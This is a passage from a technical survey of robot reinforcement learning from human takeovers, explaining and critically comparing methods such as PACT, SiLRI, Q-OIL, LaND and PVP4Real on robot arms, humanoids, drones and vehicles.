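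Their method, PACT, lowers the values of those steps. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate progress from 0 to 1. If the estimate drops by more than 0.045 within four steps, PACT marks a poor stretch, which ends when progress has resumed or the operator takes over. It then compares two actions at the takeover, the operator's and the robot's:

A = max(0, Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, operator's action)).

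If the critics rate the robot's action at 0.7 and the operator's at 0.6, A is 0.1. PACT subtracts A from the target of the last step in the poor stretch and less from the targets of earlier steps, down to about 5% of A for the first. It also trains the policy to move toward the operator's first action and away from the rejected one.

PACT raised average success from 58% to 82.5%, cut the operator's share of training steps from 47% to 32%, and shortened average training time from 81 to 63 minutes. The largest gain was on the hardest task, moving a component from one peg to another, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. On a block insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% for the full method, 80% when the policy ignored the operator's preference, and 60% without the correction to the values.

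PACT's value estimates ended up 0.04 to 0.15 below the rewards the episodes earned, a larger gap than HIL-SERL's on four of the five tasks. The gap isn't necessarily an error, because the operator's rescues contributed to those rewards and a robot on its own would earn less.

However, if the critics already rate the operator's action higher, A is 0 and the robot's mistake keeps whatever credit it has. If the operator's action was worse and the critics rated it correctly, PACT still penalizes the robot.

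### Following a person who is consistent

Operators do make poor corrections, and Zhao and colleagues looked for them in the spread of people's actions. In 20 demonstrations of the knot task, people moved in much the same way when they picked the knot up, but their actions scattered near the hook, where the task needs precision. The resulting method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state, with mean β(s) and spread σ(s), and solves

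maximise the discounted reward, subject to ‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ × σ(s) in every state s.

The robot has to stay close to the person where people agree and may depart from them where people vary. Each state has its own Lagrange multiplier λ(s), which a separate network supplies. The policy minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) × ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1).

When the multiplier λ is 0, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and when λ is very large, it is cloning. The multiplier rises in states where the squared distance between the robot's action and the person's exceeds κσ + 0.1, with κ = 6, and falls elsewhere. If the two actions differ by 0.35 in each of six dimensions, the squared distance is 0.74. Where σ is 0.05, the limit is 0.4, so λ rises and pulls the robot toward the person's action. Where σ is 0.2, the limit is 1.3, so λ falls and the critics have more influence on the robot's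 actions. On a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, so the policy copied the person early on and relied more on the critics later.

The algorithm doesn't quite match its derivation, which limits the squared distance to a multiple of σ². Training uses σ instead. When σ is 0.05, the training limit is 0.3 (before the extra 0.1), while the σ² form would give 0.015. The robot therefore has much more freedom than the theory suggests in the states where people agree most.

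Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks for 40 to 65 minutes each. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. They then ran 15 unassisted trials on each of four tasks. SiLRI succeeded in 100% of trials at closing a bin, compared with 93% for HIL-SERL, 67% at pushing a T-shaped block (27% for HIL-SERL), 100% at hanging a knot (0%) and 87% at picking up a spoon (47%). When someone moved the bin as the gripper approached, HG-DAgger's success rate at closing it fell from 93% to 7%, while SiLRI's fell from 100% to 93%.

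On the bin task, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a constant 0.5. The robot learned just as quickly at first, then got worse as it received more poor corrections. Without any imitation, it took about 13 minutes longer than the full method to reach similar performance.

The spread of people's actions is only a proxy for how good those actions are, though. The spread can be large because there are two good routes around an obstacle, or small because everyone shares a bad habit, which SiLRI would then follow closely.

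### Preferring a correction without copying it

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of takeover on a task where a robot arm moves a sand bag. The operator normally steered the arm back toward its route. In the second version, the operator always steered it away to a safe region, which prevented trouble but didn't advance the task. With this change, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%.

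OHP-RL reads a takeover as a preference. It stores the operator's action a_h and the rejected action a_r together, and trains the policy's action a to reduce

g(s) × (‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_r‖).

The robot moves toward the correction and away from the rejected action, while the usual reinforcement learning update runs alongside. The factor g(s), which Mo and colleagues call a preference gate, sets how strong the preference is in each state. It has nothing to do with the gate that decides when a takeover happens. In states where the operator took over, g learns to match

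1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, current action)))),

so the preference weakens once the critics rate the robot's current action as highly as the correction. In the robot's ordinary practice, training pushes g toward 0.

The reward for success is 1, so values lie roughly between 0 and 1, and this target can only vary between about 0.27 and 0.73. On a bell-pressing task, a constant target of 0.5 also gave 100% success, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When Mo and colleagues fixed g at 0.5 in all states, success dropped to 76%. Fading out the preference away from takeovers seems to matter more for success than its exact strength at a takeover.

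The table shows success rates without a supervisor, in percent. This version of PVP uses a smaller label, applies it only to the first step of each takeover, and also uses a task reward.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sand bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| HG-DAgger | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HIL-SERL | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| PVP, modified | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| SiLRI | 100 | 46 | 66 |
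| OHP-RL | 100 | 70 | 68 |

OHP-RL's lead over SiLRI comes almost entirely from the ball task. HACO, which uses no task reward, hardly learned anything. OHP-RL also needs the task reward, since the preference alone gave only 34% success on the bell task.

### Corrections on a humanoid

Taking over from a humanoid robot with jointed hands is much harder than correcting a robot arm with a 3D mouse. In *ROVE* (2026), a system from XPENG Robotics, a supervisor pauses the robot when it is close to failing. An operator wearing a VR headset and motion-capture equipment matches the robot's pose as closely as possible, then takes control of its whole body. Even skilled operators tend at first to hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time getting used to the robot's position.

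ROVE separates this *adaptation* stage from the recovery that follows. It gives a penalty of 1 for every step until the task succeeds and a penalty of 500 for a failure. Unlike HIL-SERL, it also penalizes each takeover, applying the same 500 once at the end of the adaptation stage. Because ROVE uses no discount, the takeover penalty counts fully against the operator's adjustments and the robot's steps before them, but it does not count against the recovery.

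A network learns the value of each state from the robot's attempts, the corrections and videos of people doing the task with their own hands. It gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose half the attempts from some state go on to earn a total reward of −40 and the other half −100. A network that weighted all errors equally would learn the average, −70. If estimates that are too low are penalized nine times as much as estimates that are too high, the network learns −46, which is closer to what a good operator could achieve from there.

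The policy then learns from positive and negative labels, as in RECAP, but a correction, like any other action, gets the positive label only if it is among the 30% of actions with the highest estimated advantage.

Over three rounds of practice and correction, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% to 80%, and success at putting bread in a toaster rose from 57% to 87%. HG-DAgger, which imitated the corrections, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained without corrections, and it reproduced the operators' hesitation.

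The evidence for placing the penalty after adaptation is weaker. A version of ROVE that estimated advantages over 50 steps erased the whiteboard in 13 of 20 trials (65%) with the penalty after adaptation, and in 10 of 20 (50%) with the penalty at the start of the takeover.

### When a machine takes over

Operators controlled between a third and a half of HIL-SERL's training steps in most of these comparisons. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, give much of this work to a model that watches for stalled progress. The model predicts what the camera will show after the robot's next action and estimates a value V, from 0 to 1, for how far the task has come. From the last eight changes in value, ΔV, it calculates

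risk = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ),

where i = 0 is the latest step. If V stays at 0.4 for eight steps, the risk is 0.6 × 0.005 × 5.7 = 0.017. By the published rule, the model takes over when the risk reaches 0, so this is enough. Brief drops in value, which are common when a part makes contact, need not trigger a takeover if recent progress has been good. The factor 1 − V is meant to make takeovers less likely near the end of a task, but it can't do that here, because it never changes the sign of the risk.

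After the model takes over, it searches a memory of earlier attempts for a similar situation that later improved, and uses the improved state as a goal. A recovery policy, which Deng and colleagues trained by cloning, then steers the robot toward that goal for eight steps. These steps are added to the robot's training data. The operator can still take over in an emergency.

Across five tasks, average success was 81% with HIL-SERL and 88% with UniIntervene added. Deng and colleagues report this gain of 7 percentage points as a relative improvement of 8.6%. The human share of training steps fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, a relative drop of 57%.

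*UniIntervene++* replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns during training. At each decision, the scheduler chooses among the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back to a successful demonstration, and CodePolicy, a program of task steps that uses estimated object positions. It maximises the task reward minus penalties for time and for using either kind of help. To keep the scheduler from always choosing help, the system regularly makes the robot act alone for a period, and lengthens that period when the robot does well.

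| Method | Success (%) | Training steps under human control (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| AutoSERL (automatic recovery from one demonstration) | 73.7 | 14.3 |
| UniIntervene | 83.7 | 18.8 |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7 | 0.8 |

In these tests, UniIntervene still saved labour but no longer succeeded more often than HIL-SERL. Operators also controlled a much larger share of HIL-SERL's steps than in the earlier experiments. Both sets of experiments used the same model of arm and included a whiteboard-wiping task, in which operators controlled 31% of steps in the earlier set and 63% in this one. These percentages depend on the operator and the set-up as well as the algorithm.

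With UniIntervene++, takeovers covered 56% of training steps, about the same as the operator's 54% with HIL-SERL, but nearly all of them were automated. In a ring-moving task, though, the robot's own policy increased its share of control from 36% to 91% as its unassisted success rose from 0 to 88%. Success fell to zero in the two tasks where researchers removed CodePolicy, a program written by an engineer, so that program had replaced much of the operator's effort.

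A machine's takeover also means something different from a person's. A person can object to something the reward leaves out, such as a grip that might crack a part. UniIntervene triggers takeovers using a value model trained on successful and failed attempts, so a takeover indicates only that the robot seems to have stopped making progress. A robot progressing quickly but dangerously would not trigger one. In UniIntervene++, a takeover means that the scheduler estimates that the benefit of help will outweigh a penalty chosen by an engineer.

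An RLIF-style penalty for these takeovers would therefore mostly teach the robot what the machine's estimates already contain. UniIntervene++ avoids this by penalizing the scheduler for using human help, while the robot's policy learns only from the task reward, as in HIL-SERL.

The few human takeovers that remain in UniIntervene++ may be more informative than those in HIL-SERL, because they come mainly early in training, when the robot is about to do something unsafe. HIL-SERL's operators also step in when the robot is stuck. A penalty or a learned safety limit could use that difference, but UniIntervene++ puts human and machine corrections into the same buffers and trains on them the same way.

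## When do people really take over, and which methods cope?

Researchers can rarely keep a person at the controls for hundreds of training runs, so they often write a rule that takes over instead. If the rule takes over at different times than a person would, it can make a weak method look strong.

### Rules that stand in for a person

The simplest rule triggers takeovers at random, with the same probability at every step, and mainly serves as a control. The value-gap rule that Luo and colleagues used for RLIF usually triggers a takeover when the expert's action is worth clearly more than the agent's. It evaluates each action separately and has access to the action the agent is about to take.

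In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume instead that the person compares the action a they would take with what they expect the robot to do. The probability of a takeover is then

Φ(average of [log π_h(a|s) − log π_h(a′|s)] − c),

averaged again over the actions a that the person might choose. Here π_h is the person's own policy, a′ is an action they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.98), which makes this a *probit* model. People in the model choose better actions more often, so the difference in logarithms measures how much better the person's action is.

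Suppose a car is drifting, c is 3, and a person driving it would steer back with probability 0.9, stop with probability 0.09 and go straight with probability 0.01. If they expect the car to go straight, they take over with probability 0.86. If they think the car is equally likely to steer back or go straight, that probability falls to 0.20. What the car would actually have done does not affect either probability.

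MILE trains one network as the robot's policy and another to represent the person's expectations of the robot. It fits both to the record of when the person took over, and the policy to the person's corrections as well. Steps without a takeover are also evidence, because they suggest that the person expected the robot to do about as well as they would.

On a real arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while the imitation methods hardly improved. MILE also came first or tied for first on four simulated tasks, but the simulated supervisor took over according to MILE's own formula, which favours the method. A study with ten people is a better test of the formula, which predicted their takeovers more accurately than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds did. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that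 the formula uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

### Eight people at the controls

*Q-OIL* tested whether people react to single actions. Eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The tasks involved picking up, placing or assembling objects, and the 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps. To score the recorded steps, the researchers trained a reference policy and its value function for each task.

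Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the value of the robot's state had levelled off or fallen. By the reference values, the robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. For example, a gripper might hover beside a can without making any single bad movement until the supervisor loses patience.

The paper says that participants took over when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the researchers had instructed them to do this, the result is partly circular. The tasks also involved little danger, whereas a driver whose car swerves toward a lorry wouldn't wait for several steps of poor progress.

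The study also measured how much worse the corrections were than ordinary demonstrations. When the only reward comes at the end of a task, a value of γⁿ means that success is n steps away, so the researchers could convert values into steps. By this measure, the average correction left the robot 3.16 times as far from success as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. These ratios look too large for single actions, since a robot can usually undo a bad movement in a step or two. They may come mostly from states close to the goal, where one wasted step changes the ratio a lot, or from errors in the learned values.

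The results are similar for whole takeovers. About 83% made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from success. Still, the person's action scored higher than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

The final policies often solved the task differently from the people who had corrected them, for instance by grasping an object from the other side. The reference values come from a learned policy that may have had little experience with the grasp a person preferred. A low score could therefore mean either that the correction was poor or that it belonged to a different good solution.

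### A gate that watches progress

The researchers turned the finding about timing into a new rule for simulated supervisors. If V is the reference value, the probability of a takeover at step t is

α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise.

The researchers chose a window k of 9 steps and a threshold δ of −0.158 to match the human data, and used probabilities α and β of about 0.60 and 0.38. Because the threshold is negative, the value has to fall before the higher probability applies. A fall from 0.60 to 0.44 is just enough, and with a discount of 0.99 it means that success has moved from 51 steps away to 82. If the gripper only hovers beside the can, the value stays the same and the higher probability doesn't apply. The fitted gate therefore responds more to setbacks than to the stalls that the researchers emphasise.

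The table shows how well three rules predicted takeovers in human data that the researchers had set aside.

| Rule | Predicted takeovers that were real (%) | Real takeovers predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress gate | 17.5 | 60.6 |
| Value gap for a single action | 11.4 | 44.9 |
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The progress gate is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions are false alarms. The comparison doesn't include MILE's probit model.

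A rule that predicts individual takeovers poorly could still be good enough for comparing algorithms. The researchers ranked six algorithms by final success with real users, then ranked them again with each simulated supervisor. The progress gate reproduced the users' ranking exactly (a rank correlation of 1.0, compared with 0.94 if two neighbours had been swapped). The other rules distorted the order. HG-DAgger looked better under the value-gap rule, and HIL-SERL under random takeovers.

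This match is encouraging but rests on little data. The human ranking comes from four people and two tasks, and two of the six algorithms were versions of the same method. The researchers had also fitted the gate to takeovers from the same family of tasks. The gate requires the value function of a policy that already solves the task, so it can help compare algorithms on a familiar task but can't replace a supervisor on a new one.

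### Supervisors and robots both change the timing

Other groups have studied when people take over without proposing a learning algorithm. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four scenarios, each participant could intervene once by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience of robots, who gave the robot time to solve the problem itself. The novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stalling or returning to a place it had already explored, which fits the *Q-OIL* finding.

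When a novice takes over, RLIF would therefore often penalize a robot that could still have recovered. But the study had only five experienced participants, and results differed more between scenarios than between groups of people. The researchers also built in failures where the robot got stuck or stopped exploring, so the results provide little evidence about takeovers in sudden danger.

The robot's success rate also affects when people take over. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a real robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts by an arm that would have succeeded without help either 75% or 25% of the time. When the arm's movements were easy to read, people corrected the better arm earlier, although the researchers had expected them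 to trust it and correct it later. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a less competent one the benefit of the doubt.

| | Competent arm | Clumsy arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct (%) | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly (%) | 9.8 | 2.0 |

If people become stricter as a robot improves, a fixed penalty for each takeover will punish more and more harmless behaviour. Methods that treat uncorrected steps as good enough can instead accept bad behaviour early in training. The rates in the table imply that about 26% of the clumsy arm's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% for the competent arm. Wang and colleagues report 4% and 7% respectively, which doesn't fit their other figures.

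The study's robot arm never learned, so participants didn't see a clumsy robot become competent and may have adjusted their expectations only to the arm they used. They missed fewer necessary corrections in the second half of the session than in the first, so growing familiarity seems to have outweighed any fatigue, though that may not hold over a working day.

### A bonus for the correction

RLIF gives a reward of −1 to the step before a takeover. Q-OIL instead adds a small bonus, b, to every step the person controls, on top of a task reward for success. The bonus encourages the robot to explore where the person steered it without requiring it to copy every movement.

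A bonus can propagate back to the step that caused the takeover, as PVP's labels can. Suppose the lane car earns a reward only at its destination, the centre of the lane has a value of 0.8, and γ is 0.9. When the car is drifting, "steer back" takes it to the centre, so that action is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. "Straight" takes it to the edge, where the supervisor steers it back to the centre. Steering back from the edge is also worth 0.72, so going straight while drifting is worth 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65, and the car should steer back.

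Adding a bonus of 0.2 to the correction raises its value to 0.92. Once the car has learned to steer back at the edge, a single critic assigns a value of 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.83 to "straight" when the car is drifting. That is more than 0.72, so the car learns to go to the edge to get the bonus.

Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic includes the bonus, but it takes the value of the next state from the task critic:

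Q_task(s, a) moves toward r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′),
Q_opt(s, a) moves toward r + bonus + γ × Q_task(s′, a′).

In the example, the optimistic critic's value for the correction at the edge is still 0.92. But its value for "straight" while drifting is 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.65, because the task critic's values don't include the bonus. The policy maximises the optimistic values, so it learns to steer back in both states. It also imitates the corrections, with a small weight of about 0.1.

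The standard bonus is only 0.025, but it applies to every corrected step, so ten in a row would add 0.24 with a single critic and a discount of 0.99. When the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulation, the success rate stayed about the same with two critics but fell with one as the bonus grew.

The choice between a bonus and a penalty depends partly on which part of the human record is more reliable. RLIF needs takeovers to come soon after the mistake. If people wait through a stall, the step it penalizes may be no worse than the ones before it, although the update can carry some of the penalty back to earlier steps. Q-OIL rewards the steps the person controlled, which are always known, so late takeovers don't cause it to reward the wrong steps. However, it also rewards takeovers that moved the robot away from success. Unlike RLIF, it gives the robot no direct reason to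 avoid the situation that led to the takeover, apart from the time lost to a detour.

The bonus on an action should fade as the robot repeats that action without help, because unrewarded examples in the buffer dilute it. The researchers conclude that the bonus leaves no lasting bias once takeovers become rare. In a run of about 10,000 steps with frequent takeovers, it has little time to fade.

### How the methods compared

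In simulation, with the progress gate as supervisor, Q-OIL learned faster and succeeded more often than HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, Sirius, PVP and RLIF when each algorithm had 100,000 steps. Half-trained policies supplied the corrections, to imitate the imperfect ones people give. When perfect policies supplied them, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest correctors.

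Q-OIL also beat BC+RL, which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections. BC+RL is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, so this comparison isolates the effect of the bonus.

Four people then supervised six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all. The methods were Q-OIL with and without imitation, BC+RL, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. Q-OIL succeeded most often and needed the fewest takeovers. Sirius and PVP were tested only with the simulated supervisor, so these runs don't show how well they would work with people.

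HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. Korkmaz and Bıyık also found RLIF unreliable with little data. But both methods have solved real-robot tasks in other experiments, so these results show that they learn slowly under these conditions. A longer test might have changed the ranking.

One operator supervised a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rate was 10% to 50% higher than that of the other reinforcement learning methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort. Training lasted at most 10,000 steps, except on one task, where the researchers gave the other methods extra steps so that they could succeed at all. Each test had only 10 to 20 trials.

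In the hardest tests, a two-armed robot had to stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and insert a bottle, or pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker. A large pretrained model first learned from 25 demonstrations, and a small network then learned to adjust the robot's movements.

| Task | Method | Full task completed | Training steps under human control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | BC+RL | 0 of 30 | 25.2 |
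| Backpack | Q-OIL | 15 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Coffee beans | BC+RL | 3 of 10 | 23.8 |
| Coffee beans | Q-OIL | 7 of 10 | 10.7 |

The backpack result is too large to be luck in the test trials. The coffee result could be luck, since two policies that each succeed half the time would differ by at least that much in about 12% of such tests. More trials of the same policies would not show whether the bonus was responsible, because training runs also vary by chance. The researchers who designed Q-OIL also chose the training budgets and ran all the comparisons. The operator's habits could have influenced every result on the real robots.

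### Asking people how late they were

Q-OIL can tolerate late takeovers because it doesn't try to find the mistake that led to them. Zhu and colleagues try to find it using a model of the supervisor that also looks back over several steps. In their model, every action has a cost, and the person takes over when the total over the last w steps exceeds a tolerance α, which is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted one. When a program following this model supervised a simulated humanoid, HG-DAgger's reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones, for equal amounts of data.

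In their method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the supervisor rates each takeover from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). LfDI then learns the costs by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that provoked a takeover at level 3 must have a higher cost than one that a supervisor with a tolerance of 3 or less did not interrupt. The policy learns to keep the cost low in every state and to copy the corrections.

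People supervised the training in a simple driving simulator. The table shows results on a busy four-lane highway, where a trip ended early if the car crashed or left the road.

| Method | Distance travelled | Trips that ended early (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 130 | 100 |

Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer and colleagues, treats a fixed window of steps before each takeover as mistakes. When delays were long and varied, no single window worked well. Part of LfDI's lead came from extra trips without a supervisor. Without those extra trips, its car still did much better than the others, travelling 833 units and ending 50% of its trips early. At an intersection with an unprotected left turn, LfDI completed about as many trips as HG-DAgger and crashed slightly less often.

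Much of the delay came from the experiment's design. Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to become more tolerant as the car improved, on the theory that people come to trust it. Wang and colleagues' participants, however, were stricter with the better robot. Some delays happened naturally, when people reacted too late or waited to see whether the car would recover. Early endings rose from 34% to 58% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the ratings with the tolerance they had asked the supervisors to aim for.

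## What has learning from takeovers achieved on real vehicles and mobile robots?

Researchers have mostly worked with slow machines on short routes, because a supervisor who reacts too late on a real road can wreck the car or injure someone, whereas in a simulator the supervisor only has to restart the episode.

### A car on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow a lane on a 250-metre private road. They call this the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. The car had one camera on its roof, and a network set its steering angle and speed. The safety driver could take over at any time. An episode ended when the driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then put the car back in the centre of the road while the network trained.

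The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, so the undiscounted total is the distance the car covers before the driver takes over. In the lane example, ending the trip at the first takeover would cut the always-straight car's discounted total from 10 to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, without a separate penalty.

Some takeovers had nothing to do with how the car was driving, such as when other drivers wanted to use the road. The safety driver could cancel such an episode, which restored the network to its state before the episode began.

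Random steering needed 34 takeovers to cover the road, and driving straight at a constant speed needed 11. A policy that learned directly from camera images needed one, after 35 training episodes that took 37 minutes. Another policy used a second network to compress each image into a short list of numbers. It needed no takeovers after 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 196 metres.

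These are the best results for each version, measured on the road where the car trained, after Kendall and colleagues had tuned the algorithm in a simulator. A single clean run proves little, because a car that needs help every 83 metres on average would still cover 250 metres without help about one time in twenty. The experiment shows that a car can learn a simple skill very quickly from this signal, but not how reliably it then drives.

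Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that their reward includes no destination and that a car might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic. They also expect the signal to weaken as takeovers become rarer.

### A drone among foam pillars

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, combined a takeover penalty with imitation of the corrections. Their method, IARL, trained a drone to fly to a goal without hitting anything. In simulation, the reward at each step was

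max(5 + 20 × speed toward the goal − 50 × speed², 0),

with 5 subtracted for every step under the supervisor's control. Flying toward the goal at 0.2 metres per second earns the maximum of 7.

IARL uses PPO, an on-policy algorithm, which normally couldn't learn from the supervisor's steps. Wang and colleagues treat the person and the drone as a single mixed pilot. The reinforcement learning update skips the steps the person flew, and the drone learns to copy the person on those steps instead. The value estimates still include those steps, so the penalty carries back to the drone's earlier choices.

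The simulated supervisor was unusually realistic because a model trained on 50,000 frames of people supervising an imperfect drone determined when to take over. A path planner supplied the corrections. The table shows how often each method's drone collided in ten new scenes without a supervisor.

| Method | Test flights with a collision (%) |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 40 |
| DAgger | 24 |
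| PPO, collisions penalised | 22.5 |
| IARL without imitation | 42 |
| IARL | 0 |

IARL without imitation did acceptably while the supervisor could still take over, but it often crashed without supervision. It had learned to avoid takeovers but not what to do once it was in a dangerous situation. The PPO drone stopped in one scene with a dead end, perhaps because hovering earned 5 of the possible 7 points per step.

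The real drone was 38 centimetres across and flew among foam-board pillars. Its policy started from the simulation-trained one and learned from another 100,000 frames (nearly three hours) of expert flying. It then practised in rounds of about 20 flights while an operator watched with a remote control. The share of steps under human control fell substantially but stayed above the simulated level of less than 1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy sensors and a delay of up to 0.4 seconds between observation and decision. They tested no other method on the real drone, and for safety they always had the operator ready to take over. In simulation, the weakness of the version without imitation had appeared only in unsupervised flights, so the real flights can't show whether the drone was safe alone.

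### Predicting takeovers on sidewalks

In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), the robot instead learns to predict takeovers and plans its driving to avoid them. The paper calls a takeover a *disengagement*, the usual term in road testing for a switch out of autonomous mode. The robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a camera, drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control. The person took over when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to, and then steered it back.

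The model takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of H steering actions. For each step of the plan, it predicts the probability d̂ that the robot will be under human control. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If a takeover occurs, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3.

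Takeovers are rare, so Kahn and colleagues fill half of each training batch with sequences that end in one. The outcome of the rest of the robot's plan is unknown after a takeover, so they fill the remaining steps with random actions and label them all as under human control.

To choose a path, the planner minimises

Σ [d̂ₕ + α × ‖aₕ − g‖²]

over the H steps, where aₕ is the steering action, g is the desired heading and α is a weight. The robot tries thousands of candidate sequences, carries out the first action of the chosen plan, and plans again from the next image. In the tests there were no junctions, so α was 0 and the robot only tried to avoid takeovers.

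In the lane example, suppose the model is perfect and H is 5. Going straight from the centre at every step leads to a takeover at the third step, so the predictions are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the cost is 3. Steering back once and then going straight delays the takeover by a step, so the cost is 2. Always steering back has a cost of 0. The filled-in labels make the cost higher for an early takeover than for a late one, but the planner doesn't account for any takeover beyond the end of the plan.

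A robot parked in the lane would also receive no penalty, but Kahn and colleagues' robot chooses only its heading, so it can't park. This helps explain why avoiding takeovers was enough to teach the task.

The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 takeovers in six hours, or about one takeover every 9 metres. Kahn and colleagues then tested three methods on 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk. LaND averaged 87.5 metres between takeovers, compared with 13.4 for behavioural cloning and 2.0 for their implementation of Kendall and colleagues' method. LaND's longest run was over 400 metres.

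The comparison probably favours LaND. All three methods trained on the same recordings, which the robot had made while running those methods. Behavioural cloning therefore learned mostly from imperfect robot driving, although Kahn and colleagues removed the last two metres before each takeover. Kendall and colleagues' algorithm normally collects its own experience as it learns, which it could not do here, and it received a reward of −1 for each takeover instead of a reward for forward speed. Still, LaND's lead over cloning is large, and new streets are a stronger test than the training route.

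In another experiment, Kahn and colleagues ran LaND on 1.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, retrained it on the resulting data and tested it on the same stretch. The average distance between takeovers rose from 101 to 218 metres. That is a drop from about 13 takeovers to 6, so chance could account for part of the gain, and the test doesn't show whether the robot improved elsewhere.

### Learning on the robot in minutes

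Unlike LaND, the PVP4Real method in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* learns from the person's corrections. It keeps PVP's labels and also trains the policy to copy the person. The robots started with untrained policies and received no task reward.

A four-wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics learned to drive down a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using colour and depth images. The same robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2 also learned to follow a person around an empty parking lot at a distance of about 4 metres, using an existing detector to locate the person in the camera image. Training took 2,000 steps per task, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computation.

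The baseline was behavioural cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of human driving. The table shows success rates in the corridor over 20 trials per test.

| Corridor test | Behavioural cloning (%) | PVP4Real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25 | 100 |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50 | 85 |
| Avoid a walking person | 45 | 90 |
| Stop when a person suddenly appears | 60 | 100 |

The robot trained by behavior cloning tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. In the parking lot, the Go2 trained with PVP4Real succeeded in all 100 trials, including 20 in which the person walked off at a right angle, which never happened in training. The Go2 trained by behavior cloning failed all 20 of those. The delivery robot trained with PVP4Real succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on how the person walked.

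Twenty trials are too few to rule out rare failures. A robot that fails one time in ten would still pass 20 in a row about 12% of the time. The experiments also didn't compare PVP with any other method that learns from takeovers. They show that corrections can be more useful than the same amount of ordinary demonstration, but not that PVP's labels are the best way to use those corrections.

*From Learning to Mastery* applied a distributional version of PVP to an unmanned vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A separate system detected these obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner, and turned them into 240 distances, much like the input in MetaDrive. The vehicle therefore didn't have to learn to recognise them from images.

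Training took 100,000 steps, which the paper reports as about two hours, though at ten steps a second it comes to 2.8. Takeovers became less frequent at first, then rose at around 50,000 steps when the vehicle met heavier traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its training route alone. It also handled a parked car and a busy intersection on a second route. These drives are more a demonstration than a measurement, because the paper reports no success rate and no tests of another method on the vehicle.

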